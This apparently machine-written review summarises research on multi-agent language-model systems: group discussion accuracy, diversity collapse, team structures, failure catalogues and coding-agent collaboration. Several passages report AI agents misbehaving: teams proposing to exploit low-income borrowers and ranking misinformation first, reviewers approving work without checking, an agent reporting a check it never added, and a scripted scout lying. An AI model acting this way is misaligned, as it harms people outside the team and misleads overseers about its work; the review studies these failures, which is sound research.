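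Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. People find these tasks hard too. On the three tasks tested with people, discussion raised groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents that chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, with 400 episodes per model. Groups built on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, chose the right option in about 85% of episodes. The other models' groups did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

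A discussion can fail because agents don't mention what they know or because the others don't use it. Li and colleagues separated these causes by making every agent disclose all its facts in its first message. The results showed that agents could use the facts once they had them. Across 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups.

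Only asking agents to share everything worked less well, and GPT-4.1 groups reached 46.7% on the three tasks. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round raised GPT-4.1 groups to only 24.1% on the 18 tasks, because it could not summarise facts that nobody had mentioned. In the transcripts, agents in weak groups agreed on the option that looked best before they had shared their private facts. Agents in strong groups noticed new information and made remarks such as "Your point about the dam is new to me."

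Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But each group size had its own tasks, with only five for the groups of seven, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the decline.

### Why general suspicion does not help

An agent that learns to take seriously a claim made by only one source becomes easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only the reports of four scripted "scouts". Each scout described part of the situation, and the parts overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable.

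The models differed more in accuracy as the scout lied more. Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while agents built on the smaller Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The agent could have caught the liar with a simple rule of ignoring a scout once two others had contradicted it.

Suppose a developer responds by telling agents to believe a claim only if a second source confirms it. The agents will then reject many of the scout's lies, because honest scouts often saw the same part of the situation. But in the evacuation example, they will also reject the news about the dam, which only one agent has. If the developer instead tells agents to believe every claim, they will accept the news about the dam and all the lies.

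An agent could tell the two situations apart by whether other agents contradict the claim. Other scouts contradict the liar, but nobody contradicts the agent that knows about the dam, because the others have no information about it. An agent that discounts contradicted sources but accepts unconfirmed claims should do well in both experiments. This is an inference, since Anthropic did not test such a rule on both. The rule would fail against a liar who lies only about things nobody else can see. Mythos 5 scored about 85% on each test, so a model need not give up one ability to gain the other.

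### When agreement is the failure

People who ask a group of agents for research ideas usually want several different ones, so early agreement is itself a fault. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. They ran 50 discussions per topic for each arrangement they tested, and each discussion ended in one proposal.

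They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. A program first calculates how similar each pair of proposals is in meaning, from 0 to 1. The score is then

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of proposals. Two identical proposals score 1 and two unrelated ones score 2. If their similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.4. When five experts compared sets of proposals, their judgement of which was more varied matched the score 87% of the time.

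Groups made up only of agents playing early-career researchers had a Vendi score of 8.08, where a higher score means more diverse ideas. Groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65, the lowest of the five arrangements, and the ideas from groups led by a senior expert were almost as similar to one another. When all the agents spoke as equals, those playing senior researchers produced more varied ideas than those playing junior ones, so seniority alone does not explain the low diversity. Chen and colleagues conclude that the combination of expertise and hierarchy narrows the range of ideas.

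The groups with less varied proposals also scored higher for quality. The interdisciplinary experts' proposals averaged 8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.88 for the junior groups, although the junior groups' ideas scored highest for workability. DeepSeek-V3 gave these scores and also wrote most of the proposals, so the scores are weaker evidence than the measure of variety.

Going from three agents to seven hardly broadened the results, raising the Vendi score only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Chen and colleagues treat this as a steep loss of efficiency per agent. But every discussion produced a single proposal regardless of group size, so there was little reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to the number of agents. Chen and colleagues also report that groups in which everyone reads everything settle on an idea sooner.

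#### Agents left to talk

In the basic version of the experiment in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three agents talked for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic, goal or outside information. Their vocabulary kept growing, but their messages soon stopped moving further in meaning from where they had started. Separate conversations also stayed fairly close in meaning to one another. Discussions between people on Reddit, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range of meanings.

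Across 73 conditions, Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of intervention:

- They changed the agents' settings and instructions through the randomness of word choice, the length of messages, a method of choosing words that avoids repetition, and different prompts and personas.
- They removed the agents' long-term memory, or made it favour varied material.
- They changed the group by mixing models, varying the number of agents from one to ten, using two other software frameworks and inserting random disruptions every 30 rounds.
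- They changed the models by using versions with fewer safety restrictions, weakening the tendency to agree with others, and training a model to produce varied output.

None of the thirteen reliably widened the range of meanings within a conversation. Only training for variety made separate conversations significantly more different from each other, and it did so because each conversation degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense. Raising the randomness setting from its minimum to its maximum multiplied the vocabulary of Phi-4 agents by 36, but the range of meanings within a conversation shrank to almost nothing.

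Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the study could easily have missed modest improvements. The same levelling-off occurred when a single model kept responding to its own text, so contact between agents may not be the cause. Kong and colleagues suggest that models increasingly repeat whatever already dominates the conversation. Unlike these groups, a working team keeps getting new material from test results, documents and users.

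#### Agreement on labels

Discussion also makes agents' answers more alike in more ordinary work. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five different models wrote a short label for the theme of an online comment. Over one to five rounds, the labels became more alike in wording, and the agents used words of certainty such as "clearly" more often and words of doubt such as "might" less often. In groups of three and five, the range of meanings among the labels shrank most the first time the agents read one another's labels.

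Parfenova and colleagues deliberately chose comments that human annotators disagreed about. The study had no correct labels, so it cannot show whether discussion improved the labels. But a researcher who saw only the final label and its confident wording would not know that the comment could be read in several ways.

### Order of work, sparse links and mixed groups

Several of these results favour having agents think separately before they share. Li and colleagues tested this most directly, using a procedure they tried on 18 hidden profiles. For two rounds, each agent states one or two relevant facts and a reason why the current favourite may be wrong. Agents summarise the evidence and vote only after these rounds. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 4.3% to 74.3% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure combines sharing,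 criticism and a delayed vote, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

Chen and colleagues tested groups of agents on generating research ideas. Groups whose agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's began with more varied ideas than groups that started by talking.

Keeping the agents' first answers after the discussion ends also seems sensible, though none of these studies tested this procedure. In one of Zhao's experiments, at least one of four agents had the right answer to 84.0% of questions before debate, but to only 76.3% after five rounds. The accuracy of the group's vote rose from 72.3% to the same 76.3%, so by the end no agent held a right answer that the vote had missed. If the first answers were saved, a later check could recover some of the right answers lost during debate.

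The evidence for sparse links is weaker. In Choi's experiments, letting each agent read only some of the others' messages made little difference to average accuracy, although it limited the damage in arithmetic, where Qwen groups scored 79% after five rounds instead of 67%. Dividing agents into subgroups helped Chen's groups sustain criticism and recover some variety midway through the discussion, but it reduced variety with the reasoning model o1-mini. Sparse links might also do harm in a hidden profile, because the agent that needs a fact may have no link to the agent that has it. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not vary the links.

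Mixed groups help when their members make different errors or know different things. In the study of 67 models, answers from a varied group of models beat repeated answers from one model of similar quality. But mixing models did not reliably make Kong's conversations more varied, and Parfenova's groups converged even though every member ran on a different model. Assigning roles in the prompt had mixed effects in Choi's tests. A team with roles including doctor and psychologist scored about 84% on medical questions after debate, compared with 82% by voting. A team with mathematician and economist roles did worse on school mathematics after debate than by voting.

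Appointing a dissenter can raise or lower a group's accuracy. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to be adversarial, accuracy on three hidden profiles rose from 23% to 49%. The same change lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups, which had been sharing facts well, from 89% to 31%. *Consilience* (2026) proposes deciding during the discussion whether to ask for missing evidence, challenge a conclusion or stop. This would avoid imposing dissent on a group that does not need it.

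In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues gave agents different values, based on a psychological theory of basic human values, and had them talk freely and write a constitution for their community. Communities with more varied values kept those values more stable and produced more creative principles, but the benefits diminished as variety increased, and extreme differences made the communities unstable. Because stability and creativity are different from accuracy, this result does not show that agents with varied values would answer factual questions better.

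## Comparisons of team structures on the same tasks

Most discussion experiments end when the group has answered a question, but agents at work also have to search, edit files and respond to what their tools return. A developer must decide whether to give this work to one agent or several, and which agents should communicate with each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues) compared five structures on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for the last two sets, so the study covered 260 combinations of model, structure and task set. Every structure had the same tools and task prompts.

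### Five ways to organise the same work

Suppose the question is how a planned merger will affect a company.

- A single agent takes up to ten steps. It searches the news, then the company's filings with the financial regulator, then follows one lead after another. Everything it finds stays in one context.
- In an independent team, three agents each work on the whole question without exchanging messages, and their answers are simply joined together. Nobody compares the answers or takes a vote, so if one agent wrongly reports that the merger is off, the claim goes into the result.
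- In a centralised team, a team lead gives the news to one agent, the filings to another and the effects on operations to a third. The agents report only to the lead, which checks their findings, can ask for more work over up to five rounds, and writes the answer.
- In a decentralised team, which is a peer-to-peer team, three agents each try to answer, read one another's findings and revise their own. After three rounds they settle on a joint answer.
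- A hybrid team has a lead but also allows some direct messages. The agent reading the filings can ask the one reading the news about a date without going through the lead.

Kim and colleagues published traces of a single agent and a centralised team on a question like this one. The other three descriptions come from applying their rules to the same question.

### Where teams gained and lost

The table shows the share of tasks solved on four of the six sets, averaged over the models.

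| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% | 35% |

In financial analysis, centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent. In planning, every team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. On web search, decentralised teams solved 34.7% of the tasks and a single agent solved 31.8%, a relative gain of 9.2%. Centralised teams did no better than a single agent on web search, and independent teams did 35% worse. On command-line tasks, centralised teams did 19% worse. Averaged over all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

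Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between finance and planning to how well the work divides. In the finance tasks, agents can research news, filings and operations in parallel. In the planning tasks, an agent has to make an object in the game Minecraft from the materials it holds. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the materials and a third craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the materials, so only the third agent's job was necessary. This example shows a task too small to divide, and long tasks whose steps depend on one another may fail for other reasons.

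The budgets may also not have been equal. Kim and colleagues report that they matched the structures at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But their settings allowed a single agent 10 steps, while three agents under a lead could take 45 in total and a decentralised team 27. Centralised teams also solved nearly the same share of tasks as single agents but only about a third as many per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. The matched figure therefore seems to leave out much of the teams' communication.

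Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule is to credit a team with a gain only when it beats a baseline that had at least as many resources. By that rule, the gain in financial analysis is not established, because a single agent with 45 steps might have done as well. The losses in planning are better established, because the teams did worse despite having more resources.

### Why teams lose

#### A split budget

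If 4,800 tokens have to cover the whole job, a single agent that takes 7.2 turns, the average, has about 670 tokens for each. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns, which leaves about 170 tokens per turn, and hybrid teams took 44.3, which leaves about 110. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns *T* for *n* agents:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

The paper predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. It concludes that with more than three or four agents, too little of a fixed budget remains for each agent's own reasoning.

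That limit is extrapolated from a formula based on systems of at most four agents. When Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents on two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents in web development, but total token use kept rising with team size.

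#### Context lost in messages

A team's members have to compress what they have read into messages, and Tran and Kiela's inequality implies that this can lose information but never add any. Yet Kim and colleagues found that teams failed to use a fact they had already established less often than single agents did. The rate was 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised ones, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents, depending on the tasks or model. A lead that gathers the findings in one place apparently recovers more information than the messages lose. Misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised ones.

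#### Little room for improvement

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents starts to lower the success rate once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a regression, an equation that predicts the success rate from measured features of the model, task and structure. It includes a coefficient of 0.040 for the number of agents and one of −0.236 for the number of agents multiplied by the single agent's score. The predicted effect of adding agents is therefore zero when the single agent's score is about 0.17 standard deviations above average (0.040 / 0.236), or about 45%.

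The threshold is much less exact than it looks, because the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The product term, which expresses the ceiling, was no longer significant (*p* = 0.105) when Kim and colleagues allowed for tasks in the same set resembling one another. They call the ceiling their most robust finding, but the coefficient they cite, which remained significant in the same test (*p* = 0.004), is for the single agent's score alone. It shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

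The software and command-line tasks support the 45% rule better, since it was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. But each set had only 20 tasks, so a lucky run can lift a single agent's score above 45% and also make the teams look worse. The office tasks are an exception, because single agents solved 63% of them and decentralised teams still did slightly better. It seems sensible to expect less from a team when one agent already does well, but 45% should not be used as a cut-off.

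#### Unchecked errors

The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. It could not have been 17 times, because single agents already failed 53% of the tasks.

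The order still makes sense, because a lead can catch a wrong number before it reaches the answer and a program that only joins answers cannot. But the independent team is an unusually weak baseline because it doesn't use voting, which was often the best method in the discussion experiments. In the regression, error amplification had no detectable effect of its own on success.

### What the equation can predict

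Kim and colleagues offer their regression as a way to choose a structure in advance. Its cross-validated *R*² is 0.373. To cross-validate, they fitted the equation to four fifths of the combinations, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every combination. *R*² compares the errors with those from always guessing the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

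where *y* is the actual success rate, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average. An *R*² of 0.373 means that the equation removes 37% of the squared error, but this makes the typical error only about 21% smaller, since the square root of 0.627 is 0.79. Most of the variation between combinations remains unexplained.

Measures of how the teams coordinated, such as message density and overlap between agents, also added little. The full equation includes them and has 20 parameters, but a version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents already reached 0.360.

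The equation also identified the best structure for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues had held back, compared with 20% for random choice. This is easier than predicting a success rate, because the equation can be wrong about how hard a task is and still rank the five structures correctly. But the held-back combinations came from the same six sets of tasks as the rest. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole set instead, the equation could not reliably predict success rates on it.

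They also tested it on web search with three newer models. Each time, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best, but hybrid teams never did.

| Model | Single agent | Best team | Hybrid, predicted | Hybrid, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 56% | 40% |

The 87% figure therefore supports using the equation for familiar tasks and models similar to those tested. For a new task, a developer would do better to run a single agent first, then consider how much room for improvement remains and whether agents could do parts of the work in parallel. The newer models' results do fit a ceiling, because the two models with lower single-agent scores gained much more from a team.

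### One agent playing every role

A team can help because someone has divided the task into sensible steps or because separate agents carry out those steps. Kim's comparison doesn't distinguish between these reasons, because the single agent did not receive the team's plan. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, gave one agent the whole plan. At each step, a program added the next role's instructions to a single running conversation, so the same agent might write code, review it, and then correct it.

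If all the members of a team run on the same model, they differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read. Xu and colleagues prove that one agent playing all the roles produces the same distribution of transcripts as the team, provided that:

- a tool always returns the same result for the same input;
- the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and the tools' results;
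- the model chooses its words by a fixed rule, or both versions use the same random draws.

The proof also assumes that the single agent and the team see the same history at every step, so it does not cover teams whose members keep private notes or serve users who have secrets.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-4o mini on six sets of programming, mathematics and reading tasks. They used two programs that automatically design a team's workflow, AFlow and their own OneFlow. The scores are averages over the six sets, and the costs are totals.

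| Workflow | Score, separate agents | Score, one agent | Cost, separate agents | Cost, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 78.9% | 77.7% | $6.28 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow | 79.0% | 79.4% | $2.14 | $1.71 |

The single agent did about as well overall, although AFlow's score on one set of reading questions fell from 72.1% to 68.4%. The expected savings come from reusing calculations. If four separate agents take turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens, they process 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, or 10,000 in total. A single agent that stores its calculations for earlier text processes each token once, or 4,000 in total. Xu and colleagues assumed ideal storage when they calculated the single agent's costs in the table. When they ran a small Qwen model on their own system, the single agent took about as long as the team.

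Mixing models within a team did not clearly help. In a pilot, one automatically designed workflow that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 79.5%, almost the same as a single GPT-4o mini agent running OneFlow. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web search. Mixed teams with a lead scored on average 12.6 percentage points below a team made up only of the stronger model, while those without a lead scored 2 points above it. Teams with a lead did better when the stronger model was used for the workers rather than for the lead.

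These results show that comparisons need a single agent that follows the team's plan as a baseline, at least when the team consists of copies of one model that share all their information. They also suggest that the gain in financial analysis may have come from dividing the work into news, filings and operations, which one agent could have worked through in order. Nobody has tested this on those tasks. Separate agents would still have an advantage when time is short, because they can work simultaneously, or when the material is too long for one context. Xu's tasks were mostly short, and the models were small and are now old.

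### A catalogue of failures

Success rates do not tell a developer what went wrong. The usual starting point is the catalogue by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Experts read 150 traces of teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

- faults in the design of the system, such as agents that repeat finished steps or lose the history of the conversation;
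- misalignment between agents, such as a conversation that starts again from the beginning;
- faults in checking the result.

The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* presents more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven popular systems. It reports an agreement of 0.88 between annotators, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two redesigns raised success rates by 9.4% and 15.6%. Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models alone would not remove the failures.

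The traces come from models of 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the categories remain more useful. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team in which criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view, and another in which later agents turned weak evidence into a confident probability because none of them checked it. Both cases fit the catalogue, but a third, in which agents drifted to a midpoint between their estimates, did not clearly fit.

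*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) applied the catalogue of failures to agents that act for different people and keep private information. Some failures recurred, some were more severe, and others were new because they arise only with separate users or private information. Repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations disappeared because they depend on a shared process, and each of these agents kept its own context.

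The causes of failures are also hard to determine. In *MAESTRO* (2026), different models failed in different ways, and AI judges given the same final response and correct answer sometimes disagreed about the cause. Counts of failures by cause may therefore depend on which model is the judge.

### More effective and less ethical teams

A team can also succeed at its task while harming people outside the team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this in two settings where profit and ethics conflict.

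The first was a consultancy whose agents worked as managers, specialists and interns, communicating by email. It wrote proposals for ten clients, in scenarios based on US federal agencies' cases against companies. The second was a software team in which a project manager gave jobs to programmers, who approved one another's work. One of its two tasks was to recommend news articles, and the researchers had given false stories more views on average. The other was to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

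Seven AI models graded each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics criteria came from the published principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Shen and colleagues evaluated the software by running the finished programs. They measured views against the share of false stories, and cost against missed cases of sepsis.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher for business and lower for ethics than single agents on average in both settings. In one scenario, a bank wanted to earn more from customers who often extended their loans, many of them poor or from minorities. The single agent refused and proposed fairer loans. Its response scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. The team proposed targeting postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping records to defend the practice. Its response scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

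Refusals explain only part of the difference. In the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics, and the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also rated single agents higher, at 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.38 for teams. However, only one person rated each of the 74 proposals.

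The evidence that teams were more effective is weaker. The business criteria required graders to mark down a proposal that turned to a "more generic or ethical problem", so an agent that refused to exploit borrowers lost business points for the same decision that earned it ethics points. The scenarios don't show that teams are better at business when profit and ethics do not conflict.

#### Proposed reasons

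From reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that dividing a task narrows what each agent considers. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that searched the web or projected revenue usually did not, and a constraint that the lead left out of a subtask tended to disappear. In one news run, one agent wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked likely misinformation first. False stories made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for the single agent. This looks more like an unnoticed mistake than a decision to put profit first.

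The second reason is that agents that saw a problem could not stop the others. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. In the software team, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without comparing it with their own.

This is consistent with the limits of Xu's proof. Shen's single agent also received the list of roles and simulated a discussion among them, but it kept the whole problem in one context. The team's agents saw only their own part of the problem and the messages sent to them, so there was no reason to expect the single agent and the team to behave alike.

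Transcripts can suggest causes but not establish them. When Shen and colleagues varied the size, roles and links of 90 consultancies, the ethics gap did not depend strongly on their structure. If narrow roles were the main cause, one might expect the mix of roles to have mattered more.

The differences between teams and single agents depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics disadvantage, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. Their business advantage nearly vanished too. In the news task, the newer model made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the gap of 0.14 remained. GPT-4.1 showed no general gap because its single agents also scored low for ethics. Teams of GPT-5 mini did worse at business than single agents, partly because they often failed to format their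 emails correctly. Better models can therefore remove some failures of teams, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of Cemri's conjecture, but a developer cannot assume that copies of a well-behaved single agent will behave as well in a team.

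## Trials of agents building software together

The parts of a program depend on one another, so software projects show what happens when one agent's work affects another's. Programmers keep a project's files, with a record of every change, in a repository. To change the project, a programmer usually edits a separate branch and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into the main version. If two programmers have changed the same lines in different ways, the merging software cannot determine which version to keep, and someone has to resolve what is called a merge conflict.

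Changes can also merge without a conflict and then fail together. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) describe a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent makes it faster by storing each price after the first lookup, and has the update function delete the stored price when the real one changes. Another agent, which cannot see this work, adds a function that changes many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone. But if someone looks up a price of 100 and the new function then lowers it to 80, the merged program still shows 100, because nothing has deleted the stored price.

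### Pairs of agents adding features

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether pairs of agents can avoid both problems. They wrote 199 small features for 12 open-source libraries, with an average change of 52 lines of code per feature, and paired the features to make 652 tasks. In each task, two agents each add one feature to the same repository without seeing the other's assignment. The agents work on separate copies but can message each other at any time, and each message appears in the recipient's prompt at its next step. Software then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features.

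For comparison, a single agent added both features. The table shows the share of tasks in which both features passed their tests.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

Pairs of agents built on the two best models then available thus succeeded on about a quarter of tasks, a little over half the rate of a single agent. In a revised version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models, working in pairs, still failed about half the tasks in which each agent could add its own feature alone, so difficult code does not explain the gap. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, compared with three out of ten for agents, so the division of the work is not enough to explain the gap either.

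On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds its own feature, because more features then have to pass. But if features pass independently, a 68.6% success rate for two implies about 83% for each and 47% for four, which is higher than the measured 30.0%.

### How one pair failed

One of the traced failures comes from Jinja, a library that fills in templates for web pages. Jinja has a function that groups items, for example users by city. One agent had to add an option, off by default, that treats "CA" and "ca" as different groups. The other had to add an option that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same line of code.

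The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. They agreed which of them would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and where the second option would go. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent put both options into its own version. It then wrote in its status message that the first option was on by default. The first agent had mentioned the correct default, but neither agent confirmed it or noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed.

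Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- Wrong expectations of the partner (42%). An agent hears what its partner is doing but works as if the partner's code will not exist.
- Broken commitments (32%). One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program.
- Poor communication (26%). One agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

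Each agent works on its own copy of the code, so it cannot check its partner's claims. Some successful pairs made up for this by agreeing on exactly which lines each agent would edit and having both agents confirm it, but this was rare.

### Why messages reduced conflicts but not failures

GPT-5 pairs passed both sets of tests after an ordinary merge in 14% of tasks when they could not send messages and 20% when they could. The researchers then applied two further ways of merging, one that keeps both agents' lines and one that uses a small model to resolve trivial conflicts. After these steps, pairs succeeded in 27.9% of tasks with or without messages. Messages therefore seem to have prevented mainly conflicts that software could resolve anyway.

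The remaining failures were mostly about what the code should do, which the agents discussed much less than where to put it. Pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned specific lines more often, and when an agent's first message contained a plan, the conflict rate was 29%, compared with 52% when it did not. The prompt probably encouraged the agents to focus on location, because it included instructions to prevent merge conflicts and share exact file paths and line ranges, but none to agree on defaults or data formats.

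Khatua and colleagues found that refining the prompt helped only marginally. They expect the solution to come from training agents to collaborate, not from better prompts, according to *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from the Stanford institute HAI.

### Results with newer models

Scores on these tasks have risen considerably. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, so the original success rates may be somewhat too low. On the other 469, the best published result for a peer-to-peer pair was 59.1%, and a team with a lead reached 74.4%. The paper's system, also called Relic, reached 79.1%. It turns recurring problems into rules that the software enforces, such as requiring another agent to review any change to shared code.

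These systems may differ in their models as well as their organisation. CooperBench's documentation describes an optional shared repository through which partners can exchange code, so better tools may also account for part of the rise. Du and colleagues therefore compared arrangements on 47 tasks using one model, Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent solved 26 tasks, an ordinary pair only 13 and a pair using Relic 28. The Relic pair's lead over the single agent is too small to mean much, but its lead over the ordinary pair suggests that rules can help considerably without new training.

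Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied agents whose requests come from different developers. In contradictory tasks, both requests change the same code in incompatible ways. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants it in descending order, and each agent rewrites the same sorting command. One command can do both, but merging the two versions does not produce it. In complementary tasks, the two agents' code must work together, so they have to use the same names and data formats. These are the success rates for Opus 4.8:

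| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| At the same time, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| At the same time, aware but without messages | 26% | 60% |
| At the same time, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| At the same time, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |

Having agents take turns recovered most of the loss on contradictory tasks and cost about the same as having them work at the same time. Six combinations of other models and coding tools showed the same pattern. However, a hundred agents taking turns would lose the advantage of working in parallel. Letting agents see the history of earlier edits made them more likely to overwrite their partner's work, apparently because they mistook that work for a failed attempt at their own task.

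When Opus 4.8 agents discussed contradictory tasks, they addressed the disputed code in 88% of conversations and reached a concrete agreement in 59%. But they had to check for messages themselves. They left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit. In CooperBench, messages appeared automatically, so late reading cannot explain the failures there, and faster delivery alone will probably not be enough to prevent them.

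When agents with contradictory tasks also received each other's requests, they made one agent responsible for the disputed code in 85% of conversations. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, which amounts to using a single agent.

### How common the problem is

Both sets of tasks were designed to make the agents' work overlap, so their failure rates do not show how often agents fail in ordinary projects. Xia and colleagues tested both deliberate conflicts and real changes in Django, a widely used web framework. When they changed a function that an agent's new code relied on, the combined program failed in 97% of runs, although each change worked alone. An accurate description of the finished change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. But when agents redid 417 pairs of real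 changes from Django's history, only one of 834 runs failed in this way. Reviewers had already approved those changes and may have removed incompatibilities, so the rate before review is unknown.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) examined real pull requests by coding agents and found a merge conflict rate of 19.8% between copies of the same agent. About 42% of the conflict signals involved whole files, as when one agent edited a file that another had deleted.

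### Searching for security flaws

Agents avoid these problems when their findings do not depend on one another. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents had the same prompt and a shared forum, and each had its own virtual machine. They reviewed one another's findings, and an additional agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, the researchers also had agents work independently, each searching an assigned part of the code.

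With Claude Mythos Preview, the communicating group, or swarm, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw.

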